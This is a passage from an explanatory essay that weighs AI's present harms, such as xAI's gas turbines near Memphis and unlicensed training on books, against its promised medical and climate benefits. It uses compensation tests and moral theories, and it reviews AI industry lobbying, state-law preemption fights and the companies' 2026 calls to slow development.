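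AI's climate benefits could also be fairly small and still offset its emissions. Suppose that large models cause 350 million tonnes of emissions a year for ten years. This is a deliberate overestimate, because it is the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2035. The total would be 3.5 billion tonnes, or about a tenth of what the world now emits each year by burning fuel. AI would offset that total if it made the whole decline in the world's emissions happen five weeks earlier. If there were only a one in ten chance of AI having any such effect, it would have to bring the decline forward by about a year to offset the total on average.

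The same arithmetic applies to the constraints that Schmidt opposes. A rule that halved those emissions would save 1.75 billion tonnes, equal to about 18 days of the world's emissions. It would do more harm than good if it delayed a decisive breakthrough by more than 18 days, or by more than six months if the breakthrough had a one in ten chance. This is a serious argument against a rule that slows AI research a great deal. But it assumes that slowing AI would delay all of the world's progress on emissions, when solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars are already on sale. It also assumes that only the largest models could make the breakthrough, when researchers can use specialised models for work such as the search for new battery materials. In one American laboratory, AI cut that search from years to a few days and found a candidate that might need about 70 percent less lithium.

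Companies can run large models on cleaner electricity, an option Schmidt left out when he spoke as if the only choices were to bet on AI or to constrain it. Spencer and Singh report that technology companies signed about 40 percent of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and that data centre companies' contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half of their electricity use. Joshi objects that contracts like these let a company report low emissions while its data centres run on fossil fuels. He has a point, since a solar farm can't supply a data centre at midnight without storage, but the contracts still help pay for new wind and solar farms.

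Waiting for clean power can delay a data centre, as it would have delayed xAI's in Memphis. xAI found turbines it could use at once, but companies that order new ones now may have to wait around five years for delivery. A company that generates its own power from gas also has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs, because AI's demand for electricity swings sharply and the supply must be reliable. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, but Spencer and Singh doubt that gas plants on site would get large numbers of data centres running any sooner.

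## Who bears the harms and who gets the benefits

Adding up tonnes of emissions, or lives, doesn't show who bears the harms and who gets the benefits. A neighbour of the turbines in Southaven gains nothing from a power grid that runs better somewhere else. We don't need a moral theory to see that a company should prevent a harm when doing so costs almost nothing. But suppose progress requires the harm, because the company has fitted every control it can, no other site would do, and waiting would delay a cure. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone may then impose the harm on other people.

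### When the winners could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. The compensation only has to be possible, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. Kaldor called it "a political question" whether the landowners should actually receive anything.

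Suppose a data centre runs on gas turbines for a year instead of waiting for a grid connection. Its owner and customers gain $100 million. A thousand households nearby put up with noise and illness, and each would need $20,000 to be as well off as before.

| Change in $ million | Owner and customers | Neighbours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turbines, no compensation | +100 | −20 | +80 |
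| Turbines, full compensation | +80 | 0 | +80 |

The turbines pass the Kaldor–Hicks test by $80 million even if the neighbours are paid nothing. Amartya Sen's *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) called such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if the winners do pay, because then nobody has lost, and unconvincing if they don't, because it is little comfort to the neighbours that the winners could have paid. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the economist Vilfredo Pareto had argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it.

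Sen also objected to giving everyone's dollars the same weight. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good for the neighbours as for the owner and customers. The neighbours' loss is then equivalent to a $200 million loss for the owner, and the turbines do more harm than good unless the neighbours get compensation. The economist David Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, points out that anyone who calls the uncompensated change an improvement is already comparing one person's welfare with another's, although the test makes the comparison less obvious.

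The size of the loss depends on how analysts measure it. They often estimate how much people would pay to avoid a harm, and a poor household may have only $2,000 to spend on clean air. Using that figure lowers the neighbours' estimated loss to $2 million, even though their health is no better.

A defender of the test can reply that people who lose from one decision gain from another. If a society always chooses the larger total, nearly everyone may end up richer without being compensated for each loss. This argument is good when different people lose each time, but much weaker when the same people keep losing. A data worker like Winnie is unlikely to make up her losses in the next round of AI investment.

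### Adding up welfare

Utilitarians count welfare instead of money, which removes the bias towards people who have more to spend. They still aim for the largest total, however unequally people share it, as Sen (1999) noted in his Nobel lecture. If a day's delay led to 7,500 deaths, the illustrative figure used earlier, a utilitarian would accept a good deal of asthma in Southaven to avoid the delay.

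That makes utilitarianism the most promising moral theory for someone who wants to defend the tradeoff claim, but it is very demanding. A utilitarian has to choose the best available option, not just one that is better than waiting. Suppose that running the turbines without pollution controls raises welfare by 80 units, and running them with controls raises it by 95. Leaving the controls off is then wrong, even though it is far better than having no data centre.

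The same standard applies to the company's money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a utilitarian has to put each dollar wherever it will do the most good. A company that excuses its pollution by pointing to the lives it will save one day would have to explain why it isn't buying medicines that would save lives now. It might have an answer if its research would save more people per dollar.

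### Using people as a means

Most people think some acts are wrong even when they raise total welfare. A surgeon may not let one patient die in order to give his organs to five others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes an influential explanation called the Means Principle, under which people have a right not to be used only as a means to good results without their consent.

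The principle covers fewer of AI's harms than critics might hope. A neighbour's asthma from xAI's turbines is a side effect and not a means, because xAI could have trained Grok just as well if nobody had lived nearby. Writers have a better case, because developers needed their books and took them without asking. So do ChatGPT's users, if the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI releases products to learn from what happens. The principle makes copying a novel a clearer wrong than polluting the air a child breathes, so it probably isn't the whole of morality.

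Some philosophers defend a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. They allow exceptions only when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. The right clearly covers pollution, so the residents of Southaven could ask xAI what they get in return for the risk.

### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, doubts that the difference between a means and a side effect determines what people may do. In his view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one. Someone's objection is unreasonable if every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else.

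Scanlon's test may not favour the people whom AI harms today. A person who will die without a new drug has a stronger complaint than a neighbour who will develop mild asthma. If a delay were certain to kill her, she could reasonably reject a rule that imposed it to spare the neighbour. The test does prevent the neighbour's asthma from being outweighed by the wishes of a million people who would each like a slightly better chatbot.

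In practice nobody knows who would die, so the result depends on when people make their complaints. In the earlier illustration, a week's delay leads to 52,500 deaths, which is an extra risk of about 1 in 152,000 for each of eight billion people. Suppose avoiding the delay means running turbines that give each of 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

- **Before anyone knows who will die,** a neighbour's complaint is about 150 times as strong as an average person's, so the company should wait.
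- **Afterwards,** one neighbour has died if the company ran the turbines, or 52,500 patients if it waited, and each of them has the same complaint. Many of Scanlon's followers let numbers break a tie like this, just as they would send a lifeguard to save five swimmers instead of one. The company should then run the turbines.

Philosophers have invented cases that count against each answer. In one by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine that will seriously injure one of them. Only one outsider can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give her pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker has a 1 percent chance of being injured, so before anyone knows who it will be, each worker's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers. If we compare complaints in advance, then, she may refuse, but it seems clear that she should disarm the mine. This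 is a problem for anyone who defends the neighbours by comparing complaints in advance.

Frances Kamm's ambulance example raises a problem for the other side. Many people think a city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But they don't think it may forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if the five patients would die because she braked. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen has tried to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with.

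An AI company may begin by spreading risks across millions of strangers and later have to decide what to do about one identifiable person, like the driver in the trolley problem. The driver can spare that person only by letting five others die. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become. If they did, OpenAI did not face the driver's tradeoff, because stepping in would not have cost other people their lives.

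Another of these cases concerns Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under a flight path and is killed by falling debris. The best reply to Jeb is that he too benefits from a society that lets people pursue their own goals, even if they sometimes put others at slight risk. The same reply could apply to a Southaven resident who never uses Grok, but only while the risk to her is small.

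Scanlon also expects precautions. He thinks city officials can justifiably move hazardous waste, even though this will release some dangerous chemicals, if leaving it would be worse and they have warned everyone to stay indoors. People can stay indoors while workers remove the waste, but those living near xAI's temporary turbines can't stay indoors until July 2027, when the newest turbines may leave.

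### Asking permission

Medicine has a stricter rule for imposing risks. Under informed consent, a single patient or research participant can refuse some interventions even if many expert physicians disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. A scientist can't enrol someone who refuses, even if the scientist is sure that the experiment will save millions.

AI companies could follow this rule in some cases. They can ask a novelist before copying her book, and they can tell a moderator what he will have to look at before he takes the job. They can't give a veto to everyone who breathes the air near a power plant, because a single refusal would stop any plant, even one that would replace something dirtier. The nearest substitute is a permit that comes from a government accountable to the people affected and that those people can contest before the pollution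 starts. xAI ran turbines in Memphis for about a year before it got a permit.

Getting a person's consent is hardest when someone else decides to use AI on them. The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that such people often have "no opportunity to opt out or seek remedy". Robert Williams and the Dutch parents are clear examples.

When people have few choices, their agreement is also weaker evidence that the terms are fair. Winnie accepted the task that kept her working for 22 hours, and she would probably have been worse off without it. Sen warned in his Nobel lecture that people deprived for a long time may learn to want only what seems possible, so their acceptance doesn't show that they are doing well. Winnie's consent is a reason not to ban her job, but it doesn't make the terms fair.

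### Uncertain and distant benefits

The neighbours are already suffering losses, but the predicted cure may not arrive. A utilitarian can account for this uncertainty by multiplying the cure's benefit by its probability, as the cost-of-delay formula does.

The forecast itself may be wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for experts' mistakes. Suppose an expert gives AI a 10 percent chance of success. You think there is an even chance that her reasoning is sound, and that the true figure is 1 percent if it isn't:

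(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5%

Your doubts have nearly halved the expected benefit. But experts can also be too pessimistic about AI or underestimate the damage pollution does, so such doubts don't always favour caution.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for compensation. The owner of the hypothetical data centre can pay the neighbours because the owner already has the $100 million, but a company can't pay anyone today with a cure that may arrive in ten years. If the company promises the neighbours a share of its future success, they are in effect lending it money and will get nothing back if the research fails, so they should get cash first.

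Economists also discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a fixed yearly rate, saving 1,000 lives in the future would be worth as much as saving this many today:

| Yearly discount rate | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 742 | 370 |
| 3% | 744 | 412 | 52 |
| 5% | 614 | 231 | 8 |

Discounting future money makes sense because people can invest the money they have now, and an extra dollar will matter less to them if they are richer later. Discounting future lives is much harder to justify, since a death in 2056 is just as bad for the person who dies as a death this year. A war or some other disaster might prevent a future benefit from arriving, but anyone who has already included that risk in the benefit's probability shouldn't discount for it again.

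Discounting doesn't help critics much if Amodei is right that most of the cures could come within 5 to 10 years, because a rate of 3 percent a year would then remove at most about a quarter of their value. The same rate removes most of the value of benefits promised for the next century, but it reduces the future damage from data centres' emissions in the same way.

Scanlon's test also covers people who don't exist yet. Someone born in 2100 could object to a power plant that exposes her to radiation. But the philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that large decisions change who is born. A slower path for AI would change when people met and had children, so by 2100 most of the population would be different individuals. None of them could complain that the delay had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers disagree about how to solve this puzzle, which also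 affects complaints about climate change. The clearest complaints against delay come from people who are already alive.

### People who are ill now

The best reply to the critics is still that the status quo has victims too. A woman with an incurable cancer didn't consent to the status quo, and she is being harmed now, just as anyone living beside a turbine is.

A critic can answer that xAI causes its pollution, whereas nobody gave the woman cancer, and it is a common view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. But a government that delays a cure does more than fail to help. If it stopped a lifeguard from launching his boat, it would share the blame for the drowning. It could still forbid him to hit other swimmers during the rescue, and it can likewise forbid AI companies to harm people while they pursue progress.

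The woman's complaint is also stronger than the average of 1 in 152,000 suggests. If a week's delay took away a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, her complaint would be ten times as strong as that of a neighbour with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Her case against the delay would then win under Scanlon's test even when judged in advance. But her case depends on AI having a real chance of curing her within months, and the FDA has not yet fully approved a drug developed with AI.

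People harmed by AI may also benefit from it. A child in Southaven might one day get a better asthma drug, and data workers' children might learn more at school. A trial in Sierra Leone gives some of the best evidence that general-purpose models can already help people in poor countries.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and Gemini mostly asked them questions instead of giving them answers. Their teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions.

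An outside company wrote and scored the tests. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google & Fab AI equate this to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The data are compatible with a gain from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The trial can't show how using Gemini compares with spending the same money on textbooks or more teachers.

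The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started ahead. If an average student gained 0.26, one who started a standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started a standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Parfit suggested that people have stronger moral claims the worse off they are. On that view, the average gain makes the result look somewhat better than it was. The researchers write that they want to narrow the gaps between students, which new educational tools often widen.

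The trial is good evidence that the benefits of general-purpose AI aren't limited to companies and rich countries. But a better maths score in Sierra Leone doesn't compensate the people AI harms elsewhere, such as a family in Southaven. Nor is the trial a reason to hurry, because these students, like Pierson's, could still use existing models during a pause in building new ones.

The trial's organisers also got approval from an ethics committee and consent from parents, teachers and the students before they began. The students stood to gain from the trial, yet people who have a power plant built next to them rarely get as much say.

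### What a company would have to do

A company that says it faces a real tradeoff would owe different things under each of these tests.

| Test | What the company would owe |
|---|---|
| Kaldor–Hicks | evidence that the gains exceed what the losers would accept as payment |
| Actual compensation | that payment, in full |
| Total welfare | the option that does the most good, including any controls worth their cost |
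| Means Principle | permission from the people whose work or suffering it relies on |
| Scanlon | reasonable precautions, and a justification it could give to the person worst affected |
| Informed consent | permission before the harm begins, and acceptance of a refusal |

Even under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the easiest to pass, a company should install any control that costs less than the damage it prevents, because the neighbours could in theory pay for it and still gain. So a company can't use any of these tests to justify a harm it could have prevented cheaply. To show that no less harmful option existed, it would have to publish the sites, power sources and controls it considered, how long each would have taken, and what research would have been delayed. xAI reportedly looked at eight places before it chose Memphis, so it presumably has some of this information already.

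Companies could often afford to compensate the people they harm. If 10,000 households near the Southaven turbines each received $20,000 a year, the total would be $200 million, or about 3 to 4 percent of the $5 billion to $6 billion that 495 megawatts could earn at Cleanview's rate. A company whose computing is so valuable that it can't wait for clean power has little basis for saying it can't afford these payments.

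Money can't compensate someone who has died, and some residents would refuse any sum. If the company had to accept every refusal, it would have to build somewhere else. Under Scanlon's test, it could go ahead without the residents' agreement only if it had taken every reasonable precaution and stopping would leave someone else with a stronger complaint than theirs. A patient who would die without the research might have such a complaint, but a customer who would have to wait a few months for a better chatbot would not.

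## How the tradeoff claim serves AI companies

A company knows better than anyone else how long a safeguard would delay its research, and it usually profits when others overestimate the delay. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute is similarly suspicious of the whole industry, writing that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so absolute that people put it before everything else and excuse the damage done in pursuing it.

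The institute's example is Schmidt's bet on AI to solve the climate problem. It says people who promised technical fixes in the past had to show how the technology would work, whereas promoters of AGI only have to say that it will change everything. This is a fair description of Schmidt's remark, but less fair to Amodei's detailed account of how AI might speed up biology.

### What the promise of AGI does for companies

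AI companies need investors to pay for data centres years before any cure exists, and AI Now argues that the promise of imminent AGI keeps them investing. That promise also favours companies that are already large, because the usual plan for reaching AGI is to train bigger models on more chips and data, and few companies have enough of either. AI Now recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a similar plan, the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed, but its failure is a weak guide to the present because investors can now judge general-purpose models by what they do and what customers pay for them.

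The promise of AGI also gives governments a reason to do nothing. Restraining any one company seems pointless if another will build AGI anyway, even though existing AI is affecting voters now. According to AI Now, the Biden and Trump administrations both went further, using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American companies get ahead. The EU and three American states have passed laws despite this argument.

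AI Now's third complaint is about who counts as an expert. If AI is going to transform medicine and teaching, the people who build it start to look like authorities on both, and nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use it. The institute cites a paper in *Nature* reporting that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this complaint some support, because a mathematician guided Claude.

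The last complaint is that nobody can show the promise to be false, because AGI has no agreed definition and its predicted date keeps changing. AI Now adds that the tests companies boast about consist of closed questions with clear answers, which reveal little about whether a model could cure cancer. It also repeats the view that AI can only remix what people have already made. That view now looks wrong, because Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had done. But the proof has not settled whether AGI has arrived, so AI Now is right that the term has no agreed definition.

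A company could make its promise easier to test by naming a disease and a date. Amodei's forecast of cures within 5 to 10 years comes close because readers can check it in 2036, but by then people living near a power plant will have breathed its fumes for ten years.

AI Now shows convincingly that the promise of AGI is useful to AI companies. Its evidence is mostly public statements by executives and officials, so it can't show whether they would say something different if the promise were less useful.

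### Why speed comes first

Hao explains more specifically how the promise leads to harm. She compares AI companies to empires, and Bellan likens the belief in AGI to the Christianity that European colonists used to justify expansion, even when that expansion went against Christian teaching. According to Hao, OpenAI treated AGI as a winner-take-all race, which made speed the overriding aim.

A hypothetical example shows why such a race matters. Suppose a safeguard delays a company's product by a month. In an ordinary market, the company loses about a month of sales, which is less than 1 percent of the sales it makes in ten years. Now suppose that two companies have an even chance of winning a market that will belong entirely to whoever is first. If the same delay lowers one company's chance from 50 to 40 percent, that company loses a fifth of what it could expect to win, which is enough to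 threaten the business.

But patients would lose much less than the company from its delay. If a rival wins instead, the cure may arrive on the same day and help patients just as much. A company in a race therefore has a strong incentive to describe its own delay as a delay for everyone. That description is accurate only if all the leading companies slow down together, or if the company that falls behind was the only one likely to find the cure.

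The race may not have a single winner. OpenAI released ChatGPT well before Anthropic sold a comparable product, yet by June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). There could still be a single winner if a company used AGI to improve its own AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. Executives who expect this have a reason to hurry even if they don't care about money.

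### Lobbying and elections

The watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on U.S. federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company.

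These sums are growing quickly but are small for the companies. The $7.5 million is less than the cash OpenAI was projected to burn in three hours. One cannot tell from the totals what the lobbyists asked for, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending on candidates came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

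Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, which would have paid for the illustrative $10-an-hour raise for 1,000 data workers for five years.

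Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

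It did no better in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money therefore hasn't bought the industry control of Congress, but it shows that some of the people who warn most strongly about slowing AI will pay a great deal to prevent rules on it. Andreessen's $25 million could reflect a sincere belief that such rules would kill people, a wish to protect his firm's investments, or both.

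### The campaign against state laws

Leading the Future's main policy goal is federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of what followed, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft.

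| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | executive order by President Trump | creates a task force to sue states, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework | asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | draft bill from both parties | would override state laws for three years |
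| July 2026 | proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission | would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| November 2026 | new summary of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill | would override weaker state laws and let stronger ones stand |

Congress had not enacted any of this by the end of November 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. In January the question passes to a House with a Democratic majority. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, now describes the act as a minimum standard that states may exceed. Such a standard would be close to a defeat for the companies that wanted a single national rulebook.

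The campaign may still have had some effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. The new version is based mainly on notifying people, and EPIC said that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but people who face discrimination by an algorithm now have less protection than the original law would have given.

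Supporters of preemption can reasonably say that fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies, but the three states' laws on frontier models cover only a handful of rich ones.

The FRONTIER Act's own text would affect those laws most. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But it would preserve laws that apply to everyone, protections for children, and rules for businesses that use AI. A state could still limit pollution from a data centre or require safeguards for teenagers. Even if the bill overrode every state law in those three areas, most remedies for present harms would remain.

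### Promises and requests

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its *Proposals for the U.S. AI Action Plan*. The company asked the federal government to relieve AI companies of burdensome state laws and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It cited competition with China for both requests. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

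Copying writers' work without permission is one of the present harms, so this is the tradeoff claim in a company's own words, except that the promised benefit is an American victory in the race with China. A cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would still treat patients in Chicago, so that race can't be a reason to think that a rule would delay cures. It might be a good reason to worry about military power, or about which government's values AI will reflect, but a company that makes this argument should state those concerns and not appeal to patients' need for cures.

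The argument about data also equates paying for books with doing without them. Licence fees raise the cost of training, and some authors would refuse to sell, but a company can buy a great many books for the price of a data centre.

According to Hao, Altman has told Congress that AGI will cure cancer. A company that mainly wanted to speed up a cure could ask for quicker drug trials or for public money to create more data archives like the one used to train AlphaFold. A single national rulebook and free training data would save companies money whether or not their models led to a cure, but would not shorten drug trials.

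Amodei has made the most optimistic promises about medicine and asked for the strictest rules. In June 2026 he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and should require tests for risks such as biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He had earlier wanted governments to start with transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was far too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two, since even a light transparency law had taken almost three years to pass after ChatGPT came out. His later proposal answers some of that criticism, but it concerns catastrophic risks and would do little for a data worker in Kenya.

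### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

AI Now thinks companies benefit from frightening stories about AI as well as hopeful ones, because both make the technology look all-powerful. Hanna and Bender have argued that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea on 10,800 people.

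They ran three online experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter.

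The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
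| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The negative effect did not reappear in the larger third study. The paper's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but they give Hanna and Bender's idea no consistent support. In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

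The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments could not show whether talk of extinction changes what foundations fund or which bills a legislature has time for. A senator who is equally worried about two problems may still hold a hearing on only one.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are even less informative about the tradeoff claim, which depends on people's hopes for AI. They showed some people headlines about AI's benefits, but the hypothesis they report on concerns the frightening headlines. They also asked how worried people were, whereas the tradeoff claim is about what people will put up with. Someone can read about a cure for cancer, stay just as worried about a child's asthma, and still decide that the asthma is worth it. A better test would be to show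 people a story about AI curing a disease and then ask whether they still supported a limit on a data centre's pollution.

### What a motive can prove

A company can profit from a true claim, as a vaccine maker does when it says that its effective vaccine works. People who suspect that AI companies exaggerate the harm of delay have reason to ask for evidence, but the companies' motives hardly matter once that evidence is available.

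When there is no evidence except the company's word, motive matters a good deal. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a proposed rule would seriously delay research. A company that would lose money under the rule says that it would. Suppose such a company would say so 95 percent of the time if it were true, and 90 percent of the time if it were false. Your estimate should then become

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 percent

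so the company has told you almost nothing. Now suppose an engineer who would benefit from the rule warns that it would cause a delay. If she would do this 30 percent of the time when it was true and 5 percent when it was false, your estimate should rise to 86 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show why people pay attention to statements that go against the speaker's interests.

Many people who worry about delay have no obvious financial interest in avoiding it. Piper was thinking of her grandparents, and Josh Cason was thinking of people who would not live until Christmas. AI Now's theory explains why companies repeat arguments against delay and investors pay to spread them, but not why people with no financial interest find them persuasive. The most likely reason is that cures for terrible diseases would be very good.

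Critics have interests too. Hao sells books about the industry's faults, and the lawyers suing xAI and OpenAI want to win. A research group that exists to study the power of technology companies would have less to do if that power turned out to be harmless. These interests don't make the critics' evidence wrong. Hao corrected her water figure because Masley checked it, and his correction would have been just as right if an AI company had paid him.

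People who warn about AI's dangers are also accused of greed. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition", implying that strict rules would burden smaller rivals. Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. If asking for either more or less regulation shows greed, the accusation can't help anyone decide how much regulation there should be.

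### When AI leaders asked to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone.

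Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than everyone race. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers, and a company does best if it keeps racing while its rivals slow down. Without an enforceable agreement, each has a reason to keep racing.

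On 12 September Amodei published his call for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

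Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law for some conversations about safety. Altman said that work could begin without a waiver. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

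Calling for slower progress fits poorly with the theory that AI leaders say whatever will speed up their companies. It usually goes against a chief executive's interests, and it got these four companies sued. But calling for a slowdown is easier than pausing. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic had also raised the idea of a slowdown in June, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution may appeal to some investors.

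Anthropic had weakened its own policy by then. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" later cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic now says, as quoted by Lawfare, that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

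A company can lose its lead by keeping a unilateral promise, so keeping one is good evidence of sincerity. If the promise is conditional, the company doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree and somebody finds a way to check on them. But if the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, a careful company that stopped alone might only lose its customers to a careless one, which would make a conditional promise more sensible. Both readings fit what Anthropic did. Its behaviour would be easier to judge if it said how quickly it would have improved its models without the slowdown, because Amodei himself expects that progress "will still seem fast".

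Whatever their motives, the four leaders have made the tradeoff claim harder for their own companies to use. A company can't easily call for slower progress and then object that a safeguard would slow progress. It could argue that a year spent on safety research does more good than a year spent waiting for a substation, but safety researchers can keep working during that wait. Musk agreed in September that AI should develop more slowly, but in October his company was in court defending the turbines it had installed to avoid such a wait.
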